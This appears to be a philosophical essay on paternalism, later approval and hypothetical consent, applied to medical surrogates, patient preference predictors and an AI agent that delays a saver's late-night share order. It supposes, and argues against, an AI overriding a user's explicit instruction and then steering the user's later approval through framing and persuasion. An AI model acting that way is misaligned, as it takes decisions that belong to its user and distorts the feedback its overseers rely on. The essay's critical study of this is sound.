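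Arneson accepts some hard paternalism, but he thinks Feinberg's theory gives no grounds for stopping these smokers. Voluntariness depends on the quality of the choice when it is made, and their choice is voluntary enough. The theory also puts people in charge of their own futures. A young person may save for old age or spend everything, and a debt taken on voluntarily remains binding even if the borrower later thinks it was foolish. Someone who bans cigarettes on behalf of the smokers' older selves takes over a decision that belongs to their younger selves.

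*Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you* argues the opposing case. We do not let people harm their children or strangers merely because they care little about them, so the paper questions why a young woman should have unrestricted freedom to harm her sixty-year-old self. Nearly everyone discounts their own distant future, and a paternalist who values that future as much as the present could justify making people smoke less, exercise more and save for retirement.

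The argument has some force, particularly for people who spent the money when they were younger. But anyone who makes it can no longer appeal to the person's own will. If the woman at sixty is enough like a stranger to need protection from the woman at twenty, her gratitude is not the younger woman's consent. If they are the same person in the sense that matters, the younger woman's voluntary choice was hers to make. Defenders of subsequent consent must treat the two as the same person and yet give the older woman the final say, and they have not explained why her later opinion should take priority. Kasachkoff also asked what happens when someone approves of an intervention but regrets it after their values change again. Chwang admits that he has no full answer, though he points out that people also change their minds before an intervention.

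An AI's prediction of regret also covers only part of what future-oriented consent requires. As Feinberg noted, people can regret a choice without wishing that somebody had prevented it.

### When being glad is a poor reason

Even a correct prediction that someone will be glad can be a poor reason to act. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) first considers whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. Her reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about conceiving a child. She would love the child and would not wish that she had waited, yet Harman thinks it is clear that the girl should wait.

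One problem is that if the girl waits, she will probably love a different child later and be glad of that decision too. Harman thinks the mistake is more basic, because conceiving at fourteen would not be reasonable even as one of two acceptable options. The mother's later preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and at fourteen she does not yet have that reason.

Harman rejects the principle that we should now prefer whatever we expect to reasonably prefer later, from an equally good position. A similar principle might hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, but what it is reasonable to prefer changes with our attachments and characters. A person who enjoys challenging authority may foresee that joining the Army Reserves would make him respect it and that he would be pleased with the change. Harman thinks this does not show that he should enlist.

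The reasoning works for writing the paper because writing it is the better choice, and that is why Harman will be glad she did. In such a case, future gladness is good evidence of what one should do, though other facts can defeat this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

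Harman discusses people's own decisions and those parents make for their children, but her explanation creates a problem for anyone who wants to intervene in another adult's life. If gladness matters because it indicates that the choice was better, then the benefit, not the gladness, justifies the choice. An agent that holds an order because the saver will be glad is then relying on its own view of what is good for the saver, which the appeal to later approval was supposed to avoid.

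### Approval that the intervention produces

An intervention can also cause the approval that is meant to justify it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, imagines two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process imposed against their wishes would convert each to the other's view, and in time both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not do this to them, and warns against assaults on people's convictions and character that "offer the prospect of securing consent later on".

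He still gave later approval a role, since he held that a paternalist must be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once their rational powers develop or recover. But he also required an evident failure or absence of reason and will, and an intervention guided by principles of justice and the person's more permanent aims and preferences. If nobody knows these aims, the intervention must follow an account of what people want whatever their other aims. The forced conversion fails the first condition because both people could reason well.

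These conditions give later approval a much smaller role. Fernández Núñez (2025) opens *Paternalistic Interventions* with Rawls's warning and argues that justified paternalism always presupposes some flaw in the person's deliberation. If that is right, expected approval is a check on an intervention that already has another justification. A doctor who restrains a delirious patient should expect the patient to accept this after recovering, and should worry if she doesn't expect it, but it is the delirium that permits the restraint.

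Chwang proposes a different repair, judging approval by how it came about. Approval produced by brainwashing does not count, because brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties. When a man is held back from a bridge, whether he approves still depends on his own reasoning. If brainwashing changed someone's opinion, we should give more weight to the earlier one. This helps less with children, who may have had no earlier opinion. A cult that isolates its children teaches them values that later lead them to approve of the isolation, but ordinary parents also teach children values that later lead them to approve of bedtimes and school. Chwang leaves it to others to work out which causes of approval are legitimate.

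A rule for later approval should discount approval that comes from pressure, selective information or a change in the person's values, but count approval that comes from learning a relevant fact. A simpler rule that ignored all approval caused by the interference would exclude too much. The man at the bridge may approve only because his rescuer shows him the rotten planks, which he would not have learned about if he had walked away. The two kinds of approval are often difficult to separate. An explanation of why a trade was dangerous may teach the saver something true but leave out everything that favoured the trade.

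### An AI that stops someone and keeps talking to them

A bystander who grabs a stranger usually never speaks to him again. An AI agent that holds an order at 1:30 a.m. may talk to the saver at breakfast and every day for years afterwards. It can explain what it did, and choose when and how to ask what the saver thinks of the intervention.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems help form the preferences that their developers want them to satisfy. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. That research concerned people's own choices, so it may not extend to a delay that an agent imposed. The evidence about wording is more directly relevant. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the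 numbers are equivalent. An agent that asks "Are you glad I protected your savings?" will probably get a more approving answer than one that asks "Should I have placed your order?"

Conversations with an AI can also change people's opinions, which is a good reason to worry when an AI defends its own intervention.

The agent might argue openly for what it did or drop small hints over many weeks. The hints may be less persuasive, even though they sound more sinister, because a passing remark gives the saver little reason to reconsider.

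It is unclear whether an agent can gradually talk its users into approving of whatever it does. After holding an order, a well-behaved agent would admit it and explain why, which is close to open persuasion. Suppose that half of all savers would approve of a delay if the agent said nothing more, and that a persuasive explanation would win over two-fifths of the rest. Approval would then rise from 50% to 70%. A company that surveyed its customers after the explanation could report that a large majority welcomed the delay, but it would need the 50% figure to know how much of that approval came from the explanation.

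These numbers are invented, and an explanation might do much less to get people to accept losing control of their own money. The extra approval could still have some value. Some savers may have changed their minds because the agent gave them good reasons, and open persuasion at least lets people argue back.

A company could learn more by asking some customers before the agent explains itself, with neutral wording and preferably through someone other than the agent. It could also have the agent record, before intervening, what approval it expects, so that it can't choose the most flattering moment afterwards. The survey would have to include customers who closed their accounts in anger. Even then, good results would mainly show that the agent predicts approval well, which Sun's surgeon could also do.

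Disapproval gives the company rather more information than approval does. If the saver still objects the next morning, after the agent has had every opportunity to explain itself, the agent's influence probably did not produce the objection. The agent can no longer reasonably expect the saver to approve of a similar delay the following night, so it will need some other justification if it holds the next order.

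## Consent a person would have given

An unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion, and she cannot give it. Most people think the doctor should go ahead, and many would say this is because she would have agreed. They are appealing to hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. The doctor has to judge what she would have said at the time if she had been awake, not whether she will be grateful afterwards.

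David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses this case alongside two others. The man at Mill's unsafe bridge would have agreed to be rescued if he had known the danger, and citizens who never accepted their government's authority would perhaps have accepted it if they had been rational. Unlike the patient, these people may be refusing while others claim they would have consented.

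Saying that the patient would have agreed to the transfusion does not obviously add anything to the doctor's case for it. She wants to live, and she has people and projects to live for. If these reasons justify the transfusion, the doctor does not need to mention consent, and if they don't, it would be strange if consent she never gave could make them sufficient.

### No contract at all

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about paternalism), in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they were temporarily ignorant of their own tastes, talents and convictions. Dworkin answered that even if everyone would choose Rawls's principles, this would not be an independent argument for enforcing them. A hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so it lacks the force of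 an actual contract, which is a reason to hold people to a bargain even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed it.

Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. One might naturally tell him that he would have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only another way of saying that the solution is fair and sensible. If the player who refused could show that it was unfair, the claim that he would have agreed would leave him nothing more to answer.

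Dworkin also imagines owning a painting whose value he doesn't know. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A court cannot fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. It would be similarly unfair for an agent to hold the saver's order because at noon, before reading about the drug trial, the saver would have agreed to a delay.

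Dworkin made an exception for the unconscious patient. If a doctor has every reason to think that a bleeding man would consent to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving it, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. He loses nothing by not being asked, because he was already disposed to accept the treatment when the doctor had to decide.

Here hypothetical consent replaces an answer that nobody can obtain. It might do the same for an AI agent whose user is on a long flight when their house insurance comes up for renewal. It is much harder to see why an agent should need it with the saver, who is typing to the agent and can answer.

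### The Transitivity Argument

Even this exception may concede too much. Perhaps the doctor may treat the bleeding man because of whatever would have led him to agree, and the agreement itself is irrelevant. Enoch makes this suspicion precise in what he calls the Transitivity Argument:

1. The normative upshot (for example, that the doctor may give the transfusion) holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
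2. The person would give this consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the upshot.

The patient's underlying reasons might be that she fears death and wants to see her children grow up. If these reasons justify the transfusion, her hypothetical consent is only a by-product of them.

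Enoch considers several quick replies. One could deny the second line by holding that she would consent for no reason at all. But then it would be hard to explain why we ask what she would say if conscious, informed or rational, conditions we choose because they make people more responsive to reasons. One could also treat hypothetical consent as mere evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do may take the answer as a sign of the right action, not as what makes it right. The argument allows this reply, but Enoch thinks the reply gives up most of what people wanted from hypothetical consent.

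A better complaint is that "in virtue of" can change meaning between the first two lines. If the patient would agree out of blind trust in doctors, her trust would cause her consent without being a good reason for the transfusion. But this complaint doesn't apply when we imagine someone consenting because they are rational, since their reasons are then supposed to be good ones.

Together, the two objections make hypothetical consent hard to defend as a justification. If it matters because it expresses the patient's will, Dworkin can reply that the patient has not exercised her will. If it matters because it shows that she has good reasons, the Transitivity Argument applies.

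The conclusion is still hard to believe. Suppose a second unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions. Survival would be equally good for both women, and they have equally strong reasons to go on living. Yet treating the second patient seems morally different from treating the first, even if the doctor should treat both. The natural explanation is that only the first would have consented.

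Enoch accepts the first four lines for the sake of argument but rejects the step to the fifth. Something can depend on deeper facts and still explain something in its own right. For example, different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, so philosophers call solubility multiply realisable. If a biological process needs a soluble substance and any will do, solubility explains the process better than a particular structure does.

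Hypothetical consent may justify treatment whatever the patient's reasons would have been. She might have agreed because she feared death, loved life, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whenever she would have agreed, and only then, it doesn't matter which of these reasons she would have had. Actual consent is similar, since a surgeon does not usually have to check that a patient agreed for a good reason.

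This shows only that hypothetical consent could help justify an intervention, and whether it does depends on the conditions we imagine. The reply is plausible for "if she had been awake" and "if he had known about the bridge", because we do not care why the man would have turned back. It is less plausible for "if he had been rational", at least if being rational means responding to good reasons. We would have to work out what he has good reason to do before we could know what he would agree to, so his agreement would add nothing to the justification.

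### Hypothetical water

Dworkin's objection also needs an answer. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. People look for water because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water does not quench it at all.

Idealising is sometimes legitimate. Take the theory that to be red is to look red. Bad lighting produces counterexamples, so we might revise the theory to say that red things are those that would look red to a normal observer in good light. This revision is fair if our original reason for connecting colour with appearance also applies to how things would look in good light. If that reason applied only to what people actually see, the revision is unjustified and we should give up the theory.

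To decide whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent, Enoch asks what actual consent is for and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. He expects the purpose of actual consent to vary with the context. A broker might require a customer's signature so that it can later prove who authorised a trade, and a hypothetical signature would prove nothing. But if the signature is meant to ensure that trades fit the customer's plans, good knowledge of those plans might do nearly as well.

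### Five patients

Enoch looks for the purpose of consent by comparing five patients who need a transfusion to survive.

| Patient | What the patient says, or would say if awake | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient | Would agree | The doctor may treat her, and perhaps must |
| Unconscious needle-anxious patient | Would refuse out of fear | The doctor may treat him, and perhaps must |
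| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her faith | Unsure, but treating her is more troubling than treating the other unconscious patients |
| Conscious needle-anxious patient | Refuses out of fear | Unsure |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her faith | Unsure, but treating her is more troubling than treating the conscious anxious patient |

What the unconscious patients would say if awake does not explain these judgements, because the anxious man and the Christian Scientist woman would both refuse. Nor does what they would say if rational. If we suppose that becoming rational would cure his fear and end her faith, both would agree. Later approval does not explain the judgements either. The woman's religion might forbid her to accept blood without treating it as bad to have received some, so she could wake up happy with the result. Enoch thinks treating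 her would still be more troubling than treating him.

Enoch explains the difference by the depth of the Christian Scientist's commitment. The man may see his fear as something that happens to him and wish he could get rid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood, wants to go on wanting this, and sees it as part of who she is. The idea of measuring depth by people's desires about their own desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Enoch argues that a doctor who transfuses her commits a kind of assault on her self, whereas a doctor who transfuses the man frustrates a desire he does not endorse.

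This result is odd for a defence of hypothetical consent, because the unconscious man would have said no. Enoch has to imagine conditions that bring out the desires a person identifies with and filter out the others. Under those conditions, the man would agree and the Christian Scientist would not.

Enoch may also be too quick to set aside the man's refusal. He writes that if the anxious patient passes out, the main problem with the transfusion has been solved. But the patient has already refused, and if his refusal lapsed when he lost consciousness, a doctor could wait for him to faint, and an agent could cancel the saver's instructions as soon as the saver fell asleep. Enoch's judgement is more plausible for a man who was already unconscious when he reached the hospital.

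Another possible objection is that deep commitments now provide the whole justification and hypothetical consent again plays no part. Enoch is not very worried by this, because treating people according to their deep commitments is very close to treating them as they would agree to be treated. The woman's faith matters because it is her own deep commitment, and a different deep commitment that led her to refuse blood would matter in the same way. The doctor does not have to share her faith or think that it gives anyone a good reason to refuse.

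Enoch also describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as devoted as any other but would ask for blood if he were facing death. If he is awake and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctor clearly should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his faith counts against the transfusion, but the consent he would have given counts in favour. Enoch is unsure what the doctor should do then, but suspects that the case differs from those of both a strong-willed believer and a patient with no such faith. If so, hypothetical consent matters in addition to commitment.

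The saver could be in a similar position. Someone who has saved carefully for twenty years, and regards gambling as a weakness, may still give in to temptation at 1:30 a.m. and ask for the shares. The doctor should give the weak-willed believer blood, but it may not follow that the agent should place the order. Enoch allows that his judgement about the believer may partly reflect how good it is for the man to live, and the shares offer no comparable benefit.

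### Who has the last say

Consent also protects a person's right to decide matters that have nothing to do with his deep commitments. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He understands the risk, tells her that it is his body and his life, and asks again. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because she fails to respect his right to the last say about what goes on his food.

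Enoch therefore divides autonomy into two concerns. Non-alienation is the concern that what happens to a person should fit her deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that she should have the final say over certain matters. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy non-alienation, because a doctor who treats an unconscious patient as she would have wished is acting in line with her commitments. But it cannot satisfy sovereignty, because if the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

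Cases where sovereignty matters most support this conclusion. When a person refuses sex, nobody may go ahead on the grounds that the person would have said yes under better conditions, even if the refusal came from a desire the person does not endorse. A dictatorship that governed in line with all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the subjects would have no say.

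Respecting a person's sovereignty may sometimes allow others to guess what she would want. For example, someone who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her authority over the music. But if she insists that the note is right, the person who changes it can no longer claim to respect that authority, even if the change fits her deepest musical commitments.

A person can also care about being asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Many savers may feel this way about their money, so even an agent that correctly predicts they would say yes has a good reason to ask.

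The distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation is most useful when someone makes an informed refusal. Suppose the saver has slept well, read the company's filings and heard the odds of a failed trial, and then tells the agent not to delay the next order. The agent has good evidence that the saver is deeply committed to a secure retirement, so it can truthfully say that a delay would fit that commitment. This may make the delay less bad than it would be for a saver who loves risk, but it does not answer the complaint that the decision was the saver's and had already been made.

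This does not prove that the agent must obey. Enoch shows that hypothetical consent cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty, but he leaves open whether something else could outweigh that concern. He is unsure whether a doctor must accept the conscious anxious patient's refusal. On Feinberg's 1986 view, the patient's own good cannot outweigh his refusal if the refusal is voluntary enough, although a phobia might make it less voluntary. Someone who overrides an informed, voluntary refusal for the person's own good may have strong reasons, but they are practising hard paternalism and should not call it consent.

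Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes a harder case of refusal. A fall from a horse leaves Mr R., a 42-year-old father of three, paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. He has full decision-making capacity, but two years earlier he told his wife he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because the trauma has left Mr R. unlike himself.

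The intern can appeal to non-alienation, since Mr R.'s family has always mattered most to him. But he made his earlier statement before he knew what paralysis was like, so it may no longer express his deepest commitments. Sovereignty favours his present request either way. Death is irreversible and he has had only a few days to learn what his life could be like, so the doctors can still take time to make sure he understands this, without claiming that he has already agreed to stay alive.

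### Awake, informed, rational or better

When patients cannot make a medical decision themselves, a surrogate who follows the substituted judgment standard tries to reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. *What the patient would have decided* objects that this standard, as commonly stated, gives surrogates little or no guidance because it does not specify how competent the imagined patient should be. If a patient would refuse an operation when barely competent but accept it when thinking clearly, the standard gives the surrogate two answers.

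We can improve the imagined person well beyond competence. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to do this, such as giving the person all the relevant information, a vivid awareness of the facts, or freedom from biases. Suppose four savers place the same order at 1:30 a.m., and the agent asks whether each would agree to wait until morning. Each column below keeps the improvements from the columns to its left.

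| Why the saver places the order | If rested | And informed | And rational | And more cautious by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false belief that the company already sells three drugs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A belief that two winning bets make a third more likely | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A settled taste for long shots | No | No | No | Yes |

If the agent imagines the savers as rested but otherwise unchanged, one of the four would agree to wait. If it imagines enough further improvements, all four would agree, although none of them has told it anything new. A company that says its agent does only "what our customers would want" could therefore mean the customers as imagined in any of these columns.

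The savers would be much the same if they were rested. Being informed would change them more, but there is a good case for allowing that change. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends theories on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they were informed. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not the one she would actually have. Sobel argues that informed desires are more genuinely for their object, so the theories are not being arbitrary when they appeal to information. Similarly, the saver who believes in the three drugs wants shares in a company that does not exist.

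But Sobel is writing about well-being, not permission. Knowing what is good for someone does not automatically entitle anyone to impose it, as the argument over the salt shows.

"Rational" has two meanings, and one of them changes the question from what the savers would want to what they ought to want. The table is based on the other meaning, in which rational people reason well from their own aims. The saver on a winning streak wants to make money and has made a mistake about probability, so correcting the mistake serves that aim. But if rational people are those who want what there is good reason to want, the agent must first decide whether long shots are worth wanting. The entry in the third column for the saver who likes long shots might then change to "yes", because the agent would have included its own judgment in its description of that saver.

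The Transitivity Argument is strongest here, because the agent's view of the reasons determines what the imagined saver would say. For example, if becoming rational would end the Christian Scientist's faith, a doctor could claim that she would consent to the transfusion if she were rational. The doctor would in effect be rejecting her religion and calling the result her consent.

Giving the imagined person better values openly replaces the real person's values with the intervener's. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's claim that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. An intervener who applies that standard to an imagined saver will find that the saver agrees to whatever the intervener considers good. A saver who loves long shots, for example, agrees to wait only once the intervener has imagined that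 love away.

Ben-Moshe tests cases near the boundary by distinguishing standards a person could come to accept by deliberating from those the person could never accept, or could accept only after a nonrational conversion. The saver on a winning streak can probably follow an explanation of why earlier wins do not affect the next bet, whereas the lover of long shots can follow every argument for caution and still prefer long shots. An agent can often apply this test by giving its explanation and listening to the reply. If the saver understands the explanation and still disagrees, the agent may have been wrong about what the saver would consent to.

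### Whether there is one ideal adviser

Some philosophers go much further than the second column and imagine an ideal adviser who knows everything relevant about every life the person could lead. They usually ask what this adviser would want for the actual person rather than for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone going to a film needs to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows.

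A 2012 article on the forum LessWrong, by the user crazy88 and a co-author, summarises four objections that Sobel raised to such advisers in 1994. One is that people's perspectives change over time, so each person has many possible advisers. The saver's ideal adviser at thirty might recommend an adventurous life, while the adviser at sixty might recommend a secure one. Choosing between them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of comparing the strength of their preferences.

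Sobel also objects that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. In the later paper, he points out that someone who has had many first kisses could not experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. To avoid this bias, the adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life after living many others may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

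Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. We might think the same of living with severe brain damage, and be just as unable to judge fairly whether that life was worth living.

Connie Rosati made two related objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. She argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to be friends with someone who freely points out other people's faults. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move them no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it. Even adding information, which seemed harmless for the saver, can therefore produce a person with different values.

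Rosati also doubts that any single adviser could appreciate every life. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness affects what sort of person one becomes, unlike choosing between flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

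Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that ideal advisers are hard to imagine, not that they are impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to accounts that require the adviser to know everything about the options. An account that required only what the person is capable of knowing could avoid them. Despite his own objections, Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible available.

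The doctor with an unconscious patient can largely ignore this dispute, because the doctor needs to know only whether the patient would accept blood, not how she would rank every life open to her. The dispute matters much more for choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child or leaving a religion. A woman who leaves her church and a woman who stays may both understand the alternative well and be glad of their choice. An AI that steers a believer towards leaving because her ideal self would want it has to decide whether that ideal self is more like the woman who left or the one who stayed.

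## Letting an AI infer what a person would agree to

A doctor who relies on an unconscious patient's hypothetical consent has to work out what the patient would have said. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this factual question from the moral claim that usually accompanies it, that others should do whatever the patient would have decided. AI systems may become better than families at answering the factual question, but a more accurate answer does not by itself support the moral claim. That claim matters most when the person is awake and able to reply.

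### How well families predict

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

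Relatives usually answer for patients like S. To measure their accuracy, researchers describe a medical emergency to someone who is still competent, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask a relative or other surrogate to guess the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would appoint. Discussing treatment beforehand did not help either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

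An accuracy of 68% is not very impressive, since a coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule drawn from American opinion surveys. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, but the rule did as well as people close to the patient while using no information about the individual patient.

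### From a population to a person

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of such a rule, called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would start with a large survey asking people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then match an incapacitated patient to similar people. For S, it might predict that most young women like her would refuse continued tube feeding. If S was unusual, the prediction would probably be wrong, and her doctors might have no way to tell.

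Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor to deal with this. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on text by or about one person. For S, that text could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could give medically relevant text more weight by repeating it in training. The model would estimate which treatment S would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much say she would give her family. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

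*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet finished and formally tested a predictor of this kind. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that hospitals would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, but the highest average accuracy was 70.6%, which means wrong predictions for about three people in ten on a single question.

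Language models have done better on other subjects. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this model had the whole interview in its prompt. Years of emails would probably not fit in a prompt, and she expects a model fine-tuned on them to be less accurate. Her objection applies to fine-tuned predictors, and developers could build the predictor another way.

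Some errors would remain no matter how good the model became. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If a person would have said yes in March and no in June, there may be no single answer for a model to infer.

Training may also give a model default values that incline it towards some treatments over others. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, found that clinical language models differ in these values and in how much they adjust when a patient states a preference. A personalized predictor that adjusted too little could present its default values as S's wishes, written in S's style.

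### Whether the right answer is enough

Starke and Jox (2024) make this objection in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. More fundamentally, they argue that even a perfectly accurate predictor would not fully respect a patient's autonomy. A prediction can be right by chance, but respect has to come from another person who understands the patient's own reasoning and can take responsibility for the decision. They also doubt that keeping relatives in charge would help, because few relatives would dare to contradict a machine with a better record than theirs. Starke and Jox still thought the idea should be tested, and went on to develop the Swiss models.

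*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that a patient could therefore object to getting a treatment she did not want, or to others choosing it for reasons she does not endorse. Greater accuracy addresses only the first objection.

In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues reply that critics hold the machine to a higher standard than relatives. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying last month that she would never want a feeding tube, but has no idea why. Most people would think he respects her by passing this on. The example answers the demand for reasons, but S told her husband what she wanted, and she may not have told the model. If the model infers the same preference from her emails about other subjects, it has only evidence of what she might have decided.

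Sometimes the emails contain the patient's answer. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites a message from 1990, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Marchegiani thinks the predictor is unnecessary in such cases, because the family could read the message themselves. If no such message exists, the predictor falls back on patterns in the general population, which is misleading because its prediction appears to be based on the patient's own views. She proposes an AI system that searches the patient's records and shows relevant passages word for word, with the date and context, so that relatives can judge whether the patient was serious.

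This seems the better tool whenever a revealing passage exists. Marchegiani's dilemma may be too simple, though, because thousands of small remarks could together reveal an attitude that no single one expresses. Relatives would have trouble checking such an inference, but for patients who left no clear statement and have no relatives, a rough prediction may be the best option available, since the alternative is often a doctor's guess.

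Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that delivering the right treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy, and that other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving relatives of a burden, justify these tools better. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests why people disagree. Prediction looks futile to doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty, because it doesn't help the patient decide anything, but useful to those who think of autonomy as authenticity, which is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation. But a relative's guess doesn't help S decide either. Since nobody can give her back a say in the decision, treating her in line with her commitments may be the most respect anyone can still show her.

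Some people would object to the method itself, for instance to having a model read their old social media posts. Earp and colleagues suggest letting people choose in advance whether to have a predictor and which data it may use. This would improve the data, and it would also strengthen the moral justification, because someone who signs up has actually authorised a way of making the decision, even if she has not said what the decision should be.

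### A guess and a delegation

Once an algorithm can predict the preferences of patients who cannot speak, someone may want to use it on patients who can. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility of using such predictions to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, but does not recommend it.

The issue is more immediate for agents that act unprompted. A personal agent may be able to browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. A user who connects an email account gives the agent the ability to send messages without specifying which messages they want sent.

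An agent that expects its user to like a certain hotel has, at most, hypothetical consent to book it. If the user has said "Handle my bookings as you see fit", the agent has actual consent in general terms, and predicting what the user would like helps it make a choice the user has handed over. Without such an instruction, the agent is using its prediction in place of permission.

| What the agent is considering | It only predicts that the user would agree | The user has said "Handle my bookings as you see fit" |
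|---|---|---|
| Reserving a refundable room for a planned trip | Suggest it | Go ahead |
| Buying a $900 non-refundable flight | Ask | Go ahead only if the user normally spends that much |
| Emailing the user's sister about the arrival time | Ask | Ask, because a message is not a booking |
| Cancelling the trip because the user seems exhausted | Ask | Ask, because the user handed over the arrangements and not the decision to travel |
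| Booking a hotel that the user has just rejected | Don't | Don't, because the user has taken this choice back |

If the user can't be reached and waiting would harm their interests, a prediction can justify more than the middle column allows, much as it does for the unconscious patient. But the last row stays the same, because a delegation lets the agent decide only what the user has left open, and a user who rejects a hotel has already decided. For the same reason, "as you see fit" would not entitle an agent to hold back an order that the saver has told it to place.

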